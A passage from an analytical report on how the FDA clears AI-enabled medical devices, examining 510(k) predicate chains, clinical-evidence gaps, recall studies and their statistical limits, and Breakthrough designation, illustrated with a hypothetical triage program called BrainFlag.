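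In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) examined AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. They found that more than a third traced back through a chain of comparisons to devices with no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain.

Whether a device matches its predicate depends partly on how the reviewer defines a match. Youssef and colleagues found no mismatches among 67 triage devices, the same kind of software as BrainFlag. But *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* (Innolitics, 2026) reports that one clearance, for Aidoc's triage software for head scans, became the predicate for products that look for neck fractures, rib fractures and free gas in the abdomen. Youssef and colleagues presumably saw no mismatch because all of these products move urgent scans up a queue.

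Innolitics found that at least 85 AI devices, about one in 15 of those it could compare, were cleared by comparison with a device for a different part of the body. In at least 35 cases, the type of imaging differed too. Innolitics reports that the FDA repeatedly asked for accuracy tests in the new part of the body but never for patient outcomes. Innolitics sells 510(k) services and benefits if the pathway looks flexible, but its counts come from FDA records that anyone can check.

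It also advises companies to break one large change into several smaller steps. Bunkerhill, for example, started by measuring coronary calcium, then moved to the aortic valve and then to the mitral valve. Each step can look modest to a reviewer, even if the total change from the first product to the last would not.

The FDA does stop some new devices from being cleared by comparison with an earlier one. Artera's software predicts the course of prostate cancer. That type of claim had no precedent, so the company had to use the De Novo pathway and validate the software against patient outcomes. Ten months later, the FDA cleared Artera's breast-cancer version by comparison with the prostate one.

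Accuracy can also decline along a chain of predicates. Suppose BrainFlag's predicate catches 94 percent of bleeds and BrainFlag catches 92 percent. In a test with 150 bleeds, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance, so reviewers could reasonably call the devices equivalent. If every later device is two points worse than its own predicate, the fifth in the chain catches only 86 percent and misses more than twice as many bleeds as the first, although no single comparison looked bad. Newer algorithms will often be better than older ones, but comparing each device only with its predicate does not prevent this decline, whereas a fixed minimum accuracy would.

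The FDA rarely starts a new chain of predicates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* lists 141 main predicates for the AI devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway in 2024, and 137 of them had been cleared the same way. Fourteen served as predicates for more than one device that year, with a median of 1.4 years between their own clearance and their reuse. A predicate that has been on sale for a year or two offers much less reassurance than the device types that did well after Rogers's reclassifications, which had been on the market for decades.

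### Predicates with recalls

A predicate has to be legally marketed, but FDA rules let a maker cite one that has had a Class I recall, the most serious kind. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices of all types that had been cleared through the 510(k) pathway and had Class I recalls from 2017 through 2021. Forty-four percent had used a predicate with a Class I recall, and 48 percent later became predicates for other devices.

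Devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves, according to MedTech Dive. A companion study found significantly more recalls among devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls.

Some of this gap may reflect the type of device. Ventilators are more likely than thermometers to have Class I recalls because their faults are more likely to kill patients, and a new ventilator's predicate is usually another ventilator. The predicate's maker may also have fixed the fault already, as BrainFlag's did. The worst case is a new device that copies the feature behind the recall, and we can't tell from recall counts how often that happens. But a risk 6.4 times as high is a good reason to make companies explain how they avoided the predicate's fault, which would cost them very little.

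Medical Xpress (2023) quotes Joseph Ross, a professor at Yale, as saying that closing the loophole would take an act of Congress. In draft guidance later that year, the FDA recommended that companies choose predicates without design-related recalls, but companies do not have to follow FDA guidance.

### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a health adviser to the US government now called the National Academy of Medicine, to review the pathway. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, the resulting 2011 report, concluded that 510(k) clearance does not establish that a device is safe and effective. The original predicates were devices already on sale in 1976, and the FDA had never systematically assessed most of them, so equivalence to one of them proved little. The committee behind the report thought the problem lay in the law and recommended replacing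 the pathway instead of adjusting it. It stressed that it was not calling the devices on the market unsafe.

The FDA did not agree to replace the 510(k) pathway. Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran the agency's device center, said it should not be eliminated but was open to improving it. Three years later, the FDA published *The 510(k) Program* (2014), which explains how reviewers judge equivalence and states that it makes no significant change in policy. The agency has since drafted guidance on when a 510(k) may need clinical data, as part of a plan to strengthen the pathway.

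The committee's argument about old predicates is weaker for the 98 radiology devices that Youssef and colleagues traced. All 98 descend from four devices, three with De Novo authorization and one with premarket approval, so the FDA had judged each of those four on its own evidence. The argument is probably stronger for AI devices whose earliest predicates contained no AI, because those predicates had no algorithm to test.

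### What the makers of AI devices reported

Three audits of the evidence behind AI devices rely heavily on the public summaries of FDA decisions, which are much shorter than the files reviewers see.

| | Windecker and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 903, to August 2024 | 691, to July 2023 | 1,357, to December 2025 |
| Studies found | 505 devices with a clinical performance study | 368 with a stated study design | 34 with a registered trial |
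| Randomized trials | 12 | 6 | Not given |
| Devices linked to published research | Not counted | 272 | 12 |
| Devices with patient outcomes | Not counted | 3 | 3 |

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that makers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that they had not done one for 218, and did not say for the remaining 180. "Clinical" can be misleading here, because a test on stored scans like BrainFlag's would count. Only 53 of the 505 studies were clearly prospective, including the 12 randomized trials. Another 193 were retrospective, and the makers gave no design for the other 259.

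Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern. About 53 percent of summaries included a study design. Among those that gave a sample size, the median was 300, with a range from 5 participants to more than 374,000. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 300 cases can't rule out a failure rate of 1 percent. Only 127 summaries gave the number of test sites, with a median of four, and only 31 described the participants' demographics.

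Reporting has improved in some ways. Lin and colleagues found that 19 percent of summaries for devices cleared in 2021 or later included tests for demographic bias, up from about 3 percent for earlier devices. But the share that included safety assessment results fell from 37 to 13 percent.

Abulibdeh and colleagues' figure of three devices in 1,357 is striking but easy to misread, because they could check trial endpoints for only the 34 devices with a trial registration number on the FDA's summary pages. In three of those trials, the main endpoint mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Another 28 measured accuracy or a similar stand-in, and three measured workflow.

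They also ran an automated search for published outcome studies, but they did not systematically look for unregistered ones, and they could not open every FDA summary in full. They acknowledge that they may have missed some studies, and the publication counts suggest that they missed many. They linked 12 devices, fewer than 1 percent, to peer-reviewed publications. Lin and colleagues ran up to three searches for each device, using its name, its maker and the institutions involved, and found publications for 39 percent of a smaller group. It would be more accurate to say that three devices had FDA summaries that pointed to a registered trial with a patient outcome as its main endpoint.

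Such a count can miss later evidence, as it does for Transpara. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to have their mammograms read with Transpara's help or by two radiologists as usual. The Transpara group had about a fifth more cancers detected, with 44 percent less reading work. The trial began more than two years after Transpara's first clearance, so the 2018 summary could hardly have included its registration number. Its first results covered detection and not survival, so they would not meet Abulibdeh and colleagues' definition of a patient outcome, but they are still much better evidence than the 240 mammograms behind the original clearance.

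### Missing studies and unpublished ones

A gap in a public summary can mean that the maker did no study, or that it did one and did not publish the details. The 218 devices whose makers reported doing no clinical performance study, 24 percent of Windecker and colleagues' sample, almost certainly had none when the FDA cleared them. If the 180 devices whose makers did not say also had none, the share would be 44 percent. The makers of another 259 devices reported a study but not its design, so the problem in those cases is publication.

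Youssef and colleagues also found that none of the makers of the 98 devices they studied published the instructions they gave to the people labeling the training images. For 56 devices, the public summary did not explain how the maker established the correct answers for its tests. FDA reviewers may well have seen more than was published. The special controls for reading aids like Transpara require detailed descriptions of the algorithm, the test protocol and the data, so a maker that left these out of its public summary had probably given them to the FDA.

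Evidence on patient outcomes is more likely not to exist at all. The FDA rarely requires it for a 510(k), and tests on stored scans can't produce it. A company with good results would also have good reason to advertise them.

If the FDA made companies publish the tests they had already submitted, approvals would take hardly any longer, and hospitals could compare products before buying. Requiring new outcome trials, by contrast, could add years. So even people who think the current evidence requirements are strict enough have reason to support better publication.

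### When comparison is enough

*Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) defends comparison as the right approach for most medical devices. Cost is a large part of the case for it. In the industry survey that Rogers cites, companies spent about three times as much on FDA-related work for a premarket approval as for a 510(k). A small company that had to raise the larger sum might never build a useful product.

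Many new devices are small improvements on old ones. If a company extends its algorithm to one more scanner, reviewers mainly need to know that the new version works on that scanner and is no worse on the others. Hospitals would have to keep using the older version during a new clinical trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want many more trials, accept that software may be obsolete by the time its trial ends.

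Stored data are enough to evaluate some software. Suppose a program measures the volume of a heart chamber. Specialists can measure the same chambers on stored scans, and if the program's measurements match theirs across different scanners and groups of patients, following those patients for two years would add little. BrainFlag is a harder case because its benefit depends on what hospitals do with its alerts. Even if it found nearly every bleed, patients would not benefit if radiologists ignored the queue.

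But a trial that measured deaths would be a poor way to test BrainFlag. Suppose 40 percent of patients with brain bleeds die within a month, and BrainFlag reduces this to 38 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 9,300 patients with bleeds in each group. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose post-clearance trials of at least 2,000 patients, but a trial of 2,000 would probably miss the difference. Even at that size, testing all 1,553 AI devices with 510(k) clearance would require more than three million patients.

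Time to treatment would be much easier to measure. If BrainFlag saved 15 minutes on average, and times had a standard deviation of an hour, about 250 patients in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Few makers seem to have done anything like this. Lin and colleagues found measures of efficiency, such as time to treatment, in only five of 691 summaries.

One such study could support a whole family of products. If it showed that the first triage software for brain bleeds got patients treated sooner, a later product with the same accuracy would probably do so too in similar hospitals, and its maker could reasonably skip a study of its own. Without that evidence, matching the first product's accuracy shows only that the later product is about as good at finding bleeds.

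## Recalls of AI devices

A maker that skips a clinical study can sell its device sooner, but a serious fault that the study would have caught may then be found later and lead to a recall. Researchers have therefore compared AI devices with and without reported clinical studies, and found more recalls among those without. It is much less clear how many of the extra recalls are due to the missing evidence, because AI devices have had few recalls and the two groups also differ in other ways.

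### What a recall rate measures

A defect leads to a recall only if someone notices it and reports it, and the maker then acts. The expected recall rate is therefore roughly

share of devices with a defect × chance that someone notices it × chance that they report it × chance that the maker acts.

Suppose 10 percent of scanners and 10 percent of diagnostic programs have a serious defect. Suppose also that hospitals notice 90 percent of the scanner defects, because a scanner that won't start is obvious, but only 30 percent of the software defects, because a wrong answer can look much like a right one. If hospitals report 90 percent of the defects they notice and makers issue recalls for 90 percent of those reported, about 7.3 percent of the scanners will be recalled, but only 2.4 percent of the programs. Judged by recalls, the programs would look three times as safe as the scanners, even though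 they are equally likely to have a serious defect.

Noticing a fault is probably the weakest step in recalls of AI devices. BrainFlag misses 8 percent of bleeds even when it works as tested, so a hospital that sees 50 bleeds a year should expect about four misses. Even without a fault, there is about a one in ten chance of seven or more, so seven misses would not be enough to show a fault. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the FDA collects reports on individual cases, while many AI faults show up only across a large group of patients.

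Action can still take years once reports come in. GAO describes a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway. The FDA classified its recall as Class I in September 2022, but the maker didn't tell customers to stop using the tube until July 2024. By then the maker had received 77 complaints going back to March 2020, some involving deaths.

FDA staff told GAO they often lack the people to read manufacturers' progress reports on recalls or to check in person that customers received the warning. The agency had started hiring three more recall staff when a federal hiring freeze stopped it in early 2025. Staff prioritize the most serious recalls and the early stages of each one, so the shortage probably does more to prolong recalls than to reduce their number. The FDA had not yet formally closed 64 percent of the recalls GAO examined.

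Some dangerous products are never recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Essure, a sterilization implant that its maker withdrew from the market without a formal recall despite major safety concerns. According to the same paper, a recall's class is also a poor guide to total harm. A metal hip implant had only a Class II recall but did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler with a Class I recall.

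### Adverse event reports on AI devices

Adverse event reports could in principle give an earlier warning than recalls. Babic and colleagues looked for reports on 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Most of the devices had few reports or none, while two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 63 percent of the reports. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 percent, but the four largest product types in their table add up to 82 percent.

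A device with many reports isn't necessarily dangerous. One person who reported a wrong reading from the glucose meter had used an expired test strip cartridge, and the meter's maker may report problems more diligently than others. Researchers also don't know how often hospitals and patients use each device, so they can't calculate failures per use. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right person.

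The reports also lack detail. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date, compared with 22 percent of reports on medical devices in general. Two reports were categorized as deaths, although neither contained any sign that the device caused the death.

When something goes wrong with an AI device, the algorithm is often not the cause. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 reports submitted over six years. Problems with acquiring data for the AI accounted for 82 percent, and problems with the device, including its algorithm, for 11 percent. Patients were harmed in 16 percent of the cases, and mistakes in how people used the devices played a larger part in those cases.

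AI devices with adverse event reports are more likely to have been recalled. Lin and colleagues found that 14 of 36 devices with reports had a recall, compared with 26 of 655 without. Makers may have learned of faults from the reports, but hospitals may also report more problems after a recall because they know what to look for.

### Recalls among 950 AI devices

The best-known count is in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), which matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's November 2024 list to the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3 percent) had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, delay or loss of function for 44, physical hazards for 14 and biochemical hazards for 13.

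Lee and colleagues reported that 108 of the 182 recalls, or 59 percent, were still unresolved when their study ended. That is slightly below the 64 percent for medical devices in general, based on GAO's figures, so it probably reflects the FDA's slow paperwork more than anything about AI.

Makers began 79 of the recalls, or 43 percent, within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of the reason must be that so many AI devices were new. For a device that the FDA cleared in early 2024, for example, the study ended too soon to include any later recalls.

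But their survival analysis allows for this and still shows more recalls in the first year. An estimated 3.4 percent of devices have a recall within one year, 6.5 percent within three and 8.2 percent within five. The risk of recall in the first year is therefore about twice that in each of the next two. Although 43 percent of recall events came in the first year, only about one device in 30 had a recall that soon.

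The dates can be misleading. Lee and colleagues' chart of recall timing has a column for recalls that began before the device was cleared, presumably because some recalls of older versions are listed under a newer clearance.

Lee and colleagues then compared devices by clinical validation, meaning a test of the device's performance on patients or patient data. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, they found that devices with no validation in their FDA summaries had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 3.5 percent of validated devices had a recall, about 9 percent of the others did.

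Recalled devices without validation also averaged more recalls, at 3.4 each compared with about two for the rest. A few products can greatly affect an average like this. In Lin and colleagues' data, one device, apparently a radiotherapy product, had 27 of the 113 recalls.

The gap between publicly traded and private companies was even larger. Public companies made 53 percent of the devices but had 92 percent of the recalls, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, with an interval of 2.4 to 14.6. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch faster, but they say the idea needs further study. They didn't measure how quickly any company launched its product, so the result isn't direct evidence on speed.

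There are more ordinary explanations. The big scanner manufacturers are mostly public companies, and they have many more machines in use than start-ups. A company with 5,000 scanners in hospitals will hear about a rare fault sooner than one with 20 customers, and it probably has more staff to track complaints and file recall paperwork.

Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The data don't support so strong a claim. Devices without validation have more recalls after adjustment, but the adjustment left out whether a device includes hardware, which matters a great deal.

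### How the gap shrinks after adjustment

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did adjust for hardware. It tracked the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had audited, following each from FDA authorization until its first recall or the end of August 2024. Forty-three devices, or 4.8 percent, were recalled. The study separated makers that said they had done no clinical study from makers that didn't say, whereas Lee and colleagues had relied on whether a summary reported any validation.

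| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall | Modeled one-year risk for a baseline device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| None done | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

Devices without a study had three times the raw recall rate of devices with one, but their modeled risk of recall at one year is only a third higher. The modeled risks are for one typical product, a radiology device from a North American company with no reported problems after launch. Its modeled risk with a study is higher than the raw rate of 2.6 percent for devices with one because it combines hardware with software.

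The model gives the chance that a device has had a recall by time t as

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^α × e^η).

Here λ sets the time scale, and α determines whether recalls become more or less frequent as a device gets older. η is the sum of the effects of the device's characteristics, such as its specialty and whether it includes hardware. Each effect can be written as a hazard ratio, the factor by which that characteristic multiplies the recall rate at every age.

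For devices whose makers didn't say whether they had done a study, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. The interval includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and effects larger than the raw gap. Ren and colleagues still describe missing information as a risk factor because they required only an 80 percent probability that the hazard was higher. They did not list the known absence of a study among the factors that met this standard, although it is the more direct test of whether missing evidence matters.

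The estimates also depend on the statistical method. Ren and colleagues tested more than 30 characteristics with only 43 recalled devices, so an ordinary model could easily have found patterns that were due to chance. To prevent this, they used a statistical prior, an assumption about how large the effects are likely to be. They tried priors that assumed about five, ten or fifteen characteristics really mattered, and chose five after finding that all three fitted the data about equally well. The prior pulls weakly supported effects toward zero and leaves strong ones mostly unchanged. This precaution is sensible, but a modest estimate may partly reflect the prior. With so few recalls, a true doubling of the risk could be estimated as an increase of something like 1.4 times.

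The model may also adjust for too much, because it includes the problems that users and makers reported after launch. Suppose a missing study lets a software fault through, the fault leads to reports, and the reports lead to a recall. Adjusting for the reports then removes some of the effect the model is meant to measure.

Reported problems are also an awkward predictor because Ren and colleagues took some of them from field safety notices, which makers issue in Europe when they correct a device. Devices that appeared only in the European notices had 4.3 times the hazard of being recalled in the US. This is unsurprising, since a notice and a recall may be for the same correction.

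The threefold gap is probably too large because it ignores other differences between the devices, and the gap of one third may be too small. Forty-three recalled devices are too few to say much more.

### Confounding by hardware

Recalls affected 29 of 239 devices that combine software with hardware (12.1 percent) and 14 of 664 standalone software products (2.1 percent). Most of this difference remained after adjustment, with a hazard ratio of 4.45 (interval 1.92 to 10.66).

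A scanner has many more parts that can fail than a program does. Lin and colleagues' list of AI device recalls includes a probe handle that could crack, a battery that ran down too soon, grease that caused marks on images of the head, and a device that could be loud enough during scans to damage a patient's hearing. Better testing of the algorithm would not have prevented any of these recalls.

Hardware makes the comparison misleading if devices that include it are also less likely to have a clinical study. This is quite plausible, because a manufacturer that adds an AI feature to a scanner may be able to show equivalence with engineering tests, while a company that sells only a diagnostic algorithm has little evidence to give the FDA except the algorithm's performance on patient data.

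Ren and colleagues don't say how many of the devices without a study included hardware. If recall rates depended only on hardware, about 57 percent of the devices without a study and 5 percent of those with one would need to include it to produce the whole gap. That difference seems too extreme. If the shares were 40 percent and 15 percent, the recall rates would be 6.1 and 3.6 percent, a ratio of 1.7. Hardware could therefore explain a good part of the threefold gap, with missing evidence or other causes explaining the rest.

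### Why the counts differ

Lin and colleagues found 113 recalls among the 691 AI devices they audited. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) found 162 among 878 AI devices with 510(k) clearance.

| | AI devices | Recalls counted up to | Devices with a recall | Total recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
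| Lee and colleagues | 950 | November 2024 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | August 2024 | 43 (4.8%) | Not counted |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | November 2024 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not given | Not given | 162 |

The totals differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Suppose a manufacturer recalls six scanner models that use the same faulty software. Lee and colleagues could count six events, because they counted each pairing of a device with a recall number. GAO would count one, because it grouped everything in the same recall event. Ren and colleagues would count six devices, but they would count a scanner only once even if it had six recalls. The shares of devices with a recall are therefore easier to compare than the totals.

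Even those shares aren't quite consistent. Lee and colleagues studied 47 more devices than Ren and colleagues and covered about three more months of recalls, but they found 17 more devices with a recall. At the rates in their survival analysis, the extra devices and months would account for perhaps six of those. The remaining difference of about 11 is large relative to the smaller count of 43, and it probably comes from how each team matched recalls to devices.

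All four counts are also out of date, because the number of devices has kept growing. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that the FDA's list had grown to 1,247 devices by late August 2025, and it reached 1,614 a year later. Most of the newer devices have not been on sale long enough for a late recall.

### What caused the recalls

The FDA's database lists a root cause for each recall, usually from the manufacturer's own investigation. Chen and colleagues found that software design caused 68 of the 162 AI recalls, or 42 percent, compared with 7 percent of recalls of 510(k) devices in general. Device design accounted for another 8 percent of the AI recalls, and process design and process control for 7 percent each.

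In another 37 cases, or 23 percent, the manufacturer was still investigating, compared with 9 percent for all 510(k) devices. Excluding the unfinished investigations, software design caused 54 percent of the AI recalls.

Chen and colleagues also compared AI devices with other devices that use software. Software problems of all kinds caused 46 percent of the AI recalls and 39 percent of the others. The comparison is weak because they found the other devices partly by searching for the word "software" in the stated cause of the recall, so that group was bound to have many software problems.

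The software design category can cover an algorithm that misses tumors, a screen that shows the wrong patient, or a program that loses data. The database has no category for faults in the AI model itself, so these figures can't show how often the AI was wrong.

This matters for the argument about missing studies because a study can prevent a recall only if it can find the fault. A clinical study is a good way to detect low sensitivity, which was the reason for one of the recalls Lin and colleagues list, but a poor way to find a dosing error that appears only with an unusual combination of settings. Ordinary software testing would be better for that, and neither kind of test is likely to reveal that a handle will crack after a year of use. A clinical trial at one hospital with one type of scanner would still have missed the fault that led to BrainFlag's recall.

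### Recalls of devices with stronger evidence

Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval, which normally need clinical trials, were recalled more often than devices with 510(k) clearance. One might expect the opposite if clinical studies prevented most recalls. The study covered 28,556 devices of all kinds that entered the US market from 2008 to 2017 and followed them until the end of 2019. Of the devices with premarket approval, 27 percent had a recall, compared with 11 percent of those with 510(k) clearance. After adjustment for time on the market and medical specialty, premarket approval was associated with a recall hazard 2.7 times as high as for 510(k) clearance. For Class I recalls alone, the hazard was 7.3 times as high.

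Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, whose faults are more dangerous. The FDA also often requires their makers to keep studying them after launch, which makes faults more likely to be found. Dubin and colleagues counted later modifications as part of the original device, so a device modified many times had more chances of a recall. For these reasons, the recalls don't show that clinical trials make devices less safe.

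Many earlier researchers reached the opposite conclusion because they looked mainly at recalled devices. About 97 percent of the recalled devices in Dubin and colleagues' data had 510(k) clearance, but so did 99 percent of all the devices, so the 97 percent figure doesn't show that cleared devices are recalled more often.

The same problem appears among AI devices. Windecker and colleagues report recalls by study design, and the rates here are calculated from their figures. Of the 193 devices with retrospective studies, one had a recall (0.5 percent). Of the 53 with prospective studies, including randomized trials, four did (7.5 percent). The numbers are tiny, but the devices with better studies were recalled more often. Makers of riskier products probably run better studies, just as they do for premarket approval. If confounding explains this pattern, it may also distort the recall rates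 of devices that have no study.

AI devices don't seem to be recalled unusually often. Lee and colleagues estimate that 8.2 percent are recalled within five years, a similar pace to the 12.6 percent within nine years that Dubin and colleagues report for all 510(k) devices. Recall rates vary more by type of product. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, 6.2 percent of plastic surgery devices had a recall, compared with 11.4 percent of all other 510(k) devices cleared from 2008 to 2023. Dubin and colleagues found an especially high rate in radiology, at 16 percent. About three-quarters of AI devices are in radiology, so their recall rate is lower than one might expect. Standalone software may be safer than scanners, or hospitals may be slower to notice when it goes wrong.

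*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) examined the predicates of 35,176 devices with 510(k) clearance, of which 11.4 percent had a Class I or Class II recall. A device whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls was 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled itself (confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8). Fewer than 1 percent of devices had such predicates.

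They also found slightly more recalls among devices that cited more predicates or newer ones. When the newest predicate was one standard deviation older, the chance of a recall was 0.8 percentage points lower. The effect is small but relevant to AI devices, whose makers often cite predicates that have been on sale for only a year or two. Hospitals then have less time to find a fault before another company builds on the same design.

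The researchers do not think their results count against the pathway as a whole. Karaca-Mandic, one of them, said in a University of Minnesota research brief that the 510(k) process "energizes innovation and competition" and that more guidance from the regulator could make it safer.

### Missing evidence and the effect of speed

Missing evidence probably leads to some additional recalls of AI devices. The raw difference is large, devices without validation still had more recalls after Lee and colleagues' adjustment, and a company that tests less will plausibly find fewer of its own mistakes. But Lee and colleagues and Ren and colleagues used the same FDA list and recall records, and most of their devices were the same, so their agreement is much weaker support than two independent studies would give. The true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to roughly the threefold difference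 in the raw rates.

Preventing recalls is only part of the case for better evidence. A program that works as designed but doesn't help patients will never be recalled, because it has no defect to correct. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective studies before sale, or having clearances lapse if the maker doesn't produce confirming data. Either could be worthwhile even if it prevented few recalls, as long as hospitals learned which products were worth using.

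None of these studies measured the effect of a faster review. A maker that skips a clinical study can still wait many months for the FDA's decision, while one that submits a large trial can get an answer in 90 days. Nearly all AI devices went through the same pathway, so they can't be compared with a sizable group that had a slower or more demanding review. Comparing devices that have Breakthrough designation with those that don't would come closer to measuring the effect, but the two groups differ in many other ways.

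Windecker and colleagues recorded when the FDA received each submission and when it made its decision, so someone could check whether devices with shorter reviews had more recalls. But difficult products would confound the comparison, as in the studies of drug deadlines. If those products take longer to review and are also recalled more often, long reviews could appear to cause recalls.

A fairer test would compare similar standalone programs that differ only in whether they had a clinical study, or in how quickly they were reviewed, but there are not yet enough of them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the recall rate from 2 to 4 percent, researchers would need about 1,140 programs in each group, or 2,280 in total. Ren and colleagues had 664 standalone programs, and even the FDA's full list of AI devices, which includes hardware, has only 1,614 entries.

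## Breakthrough designation and priority review

Breakthrough designation is meant to get selected devices to patients sooner, so devices that have it should be more useful for studying the effects of speed than AI devices in general. But the designation can affect both how long patients wait for a device and the evidence for it, and the FDA rarely publishes what the designation changed for a particular device.

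### How a device qualifies

To qualify under the U.S. Code's *Breakthrough devices* section, a device must promise more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. It must also represent a breakthrough technology, have no approved or cleared alternative, offer significant advantages over the alternatives, or be in patients' best interest for some other reason.

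A company has to apply for breakthrough designation before it submits the device for authorization, and the FDA has 60 days to decide. Companies often have little clinical data at this stage. In its guidance for companies, *Breakthrough Devices Program* (2023), the FDA asks only for a "reasonable expectation" that the device could work and could do better than current US care. Laboratory tests and published research can be enough.

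BrainFlag would probably not qualify because, although a brain bleed is life-threatening, hospitals can already buy a competitor's software that does the same job. If the company adapted BrainFlag to flag brain abscesses, dangerous pockets of infection that no cleared product detects, it could apply with a prototype's results on a few dozen stored scans and research showing that early treatment saves lives. It would not yet have to show that patients do better when hospitals use the software.

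The FDA can designate several devices for the same use, and it can't withdraw one company's designation because another designated device reached the market first. It can withdraw a designation if new data undermine the original case for it, or if the company gave false information. Johnson (2026), in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*, notes that the agency doesn't publish how often it has withdrawn designations.

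### What the company gets

Early advice may be the most useful benefit. The FDA assigns a team with relevant expertise, and senior managers oversee its work. A company can ask for a "sprint" discussion to settle one difficult question, or for a written agreement on how to run its clinical trial. The agreement binds both sides unless they change it together or a serious scientific problem emerges. A company that runs the wrong trial may have to run another, so good advice can save years even if the final review is no faster.

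Designated devices also get priority review, which means the FDA puts the file at the top of the queue and adds reviewers if needed.

Some benefits reduce the evidence needed before sale. The FDA may accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that should predict a benefit to patients, such as lower blood pressure instead of fewer strokes. For devices that need premarket approval, it may accept more uncertainty at approval and let the company collect some of the data afterwards. If a factory has a good recent record, the FDA can also delay inspecting it until up to 12 months after approval.

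None of this changes the statutory criteria for the three pathways, and premarket approval still requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. But reviewers have to judge how much assurance is reasonable. Under the guidance, reviewers of designated devices should weigh the benefit of earlier access against the harm to patients if later data showed that the device didn't work. Designated devices can therefore meet the same standard with less evidence.

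Under the program, manufacturers can postpone data collection until after launch only for devices that need premarket approval, and very few AI devices need it. For most AI devices, designation offers advice, priority review and perhaps a more flexible study.

Breakthrough designation can also make it easier for manufacturers to get paid. *Medical Devices Applying for Outpatient Medicare Supplemental Payments* examined devices that Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, considered for extra payments from 2017 to 2023. More than a quarter of the devices Medicare accepted had no pivotal study, the main trial testing whether a device works. All of these had 510(k) clearance, and some did not have to show "substantial clinical improvement" because they had Breakthrough designation. Insurers can partly make up for a regulator's weak evidence requirements by demanding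 better evidence themselves, and this exemption weakens that check.

### Designated devices that never reach the market

A breakthrough designation alone does not allow a company to sell a device. According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* web page, the agency had granted 1,320 designations by June 30, 2026, and had authorized 210 of the devices, about 16 percent. The National Center for Health Research's *Breakthrough Devices* points out that companies seeking authorization do not have to prove that their devices meet the breakthrough criteria.

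The share is low partly because many designations are recent. But the yearly counts that Johnson reproduces total 564 designations by September 2021. Even if all 210 authorizations came from that group, 63 percent of the group would still have lacked authorization almost five years later. Gupte, Nitave and Gobburu (2025), in *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices*, attribute the low share to the FDA's rigorous evidence requirements. Those requirements may be part of the reason, but companies also run out of money or abandon products, and the FDA's counts don't separate these cases from failed applications.

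### Whether designation saves time

Gupte and colleagues compared the average number of days to a decision for devices with and without the designation.

| Pathway | With designation | Without designation |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 152 | 150 |
| De Novo | 262 | 338 |
| Premarket approval | 230 | 399 |

The difference for premarket approval is 169 days. If a device prevented 100 deaths a year, having it that much sooner would prevent about 46 more. The gap is approximate because the figures for devices without the designation come from a separate source, which may have counted days differently. The gap could also understate the effect of priority. The FDA says breakthrough devices may take longer to review than others because they raise new scientific questions. Without priority, their reviews might have taken even longer.

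Breakthrough designation made no difference to the average decision time for a 510(k), the pathway that almost all AI devices use. Any time it saves the makers of these devices therefore probably comes from better advice during development.

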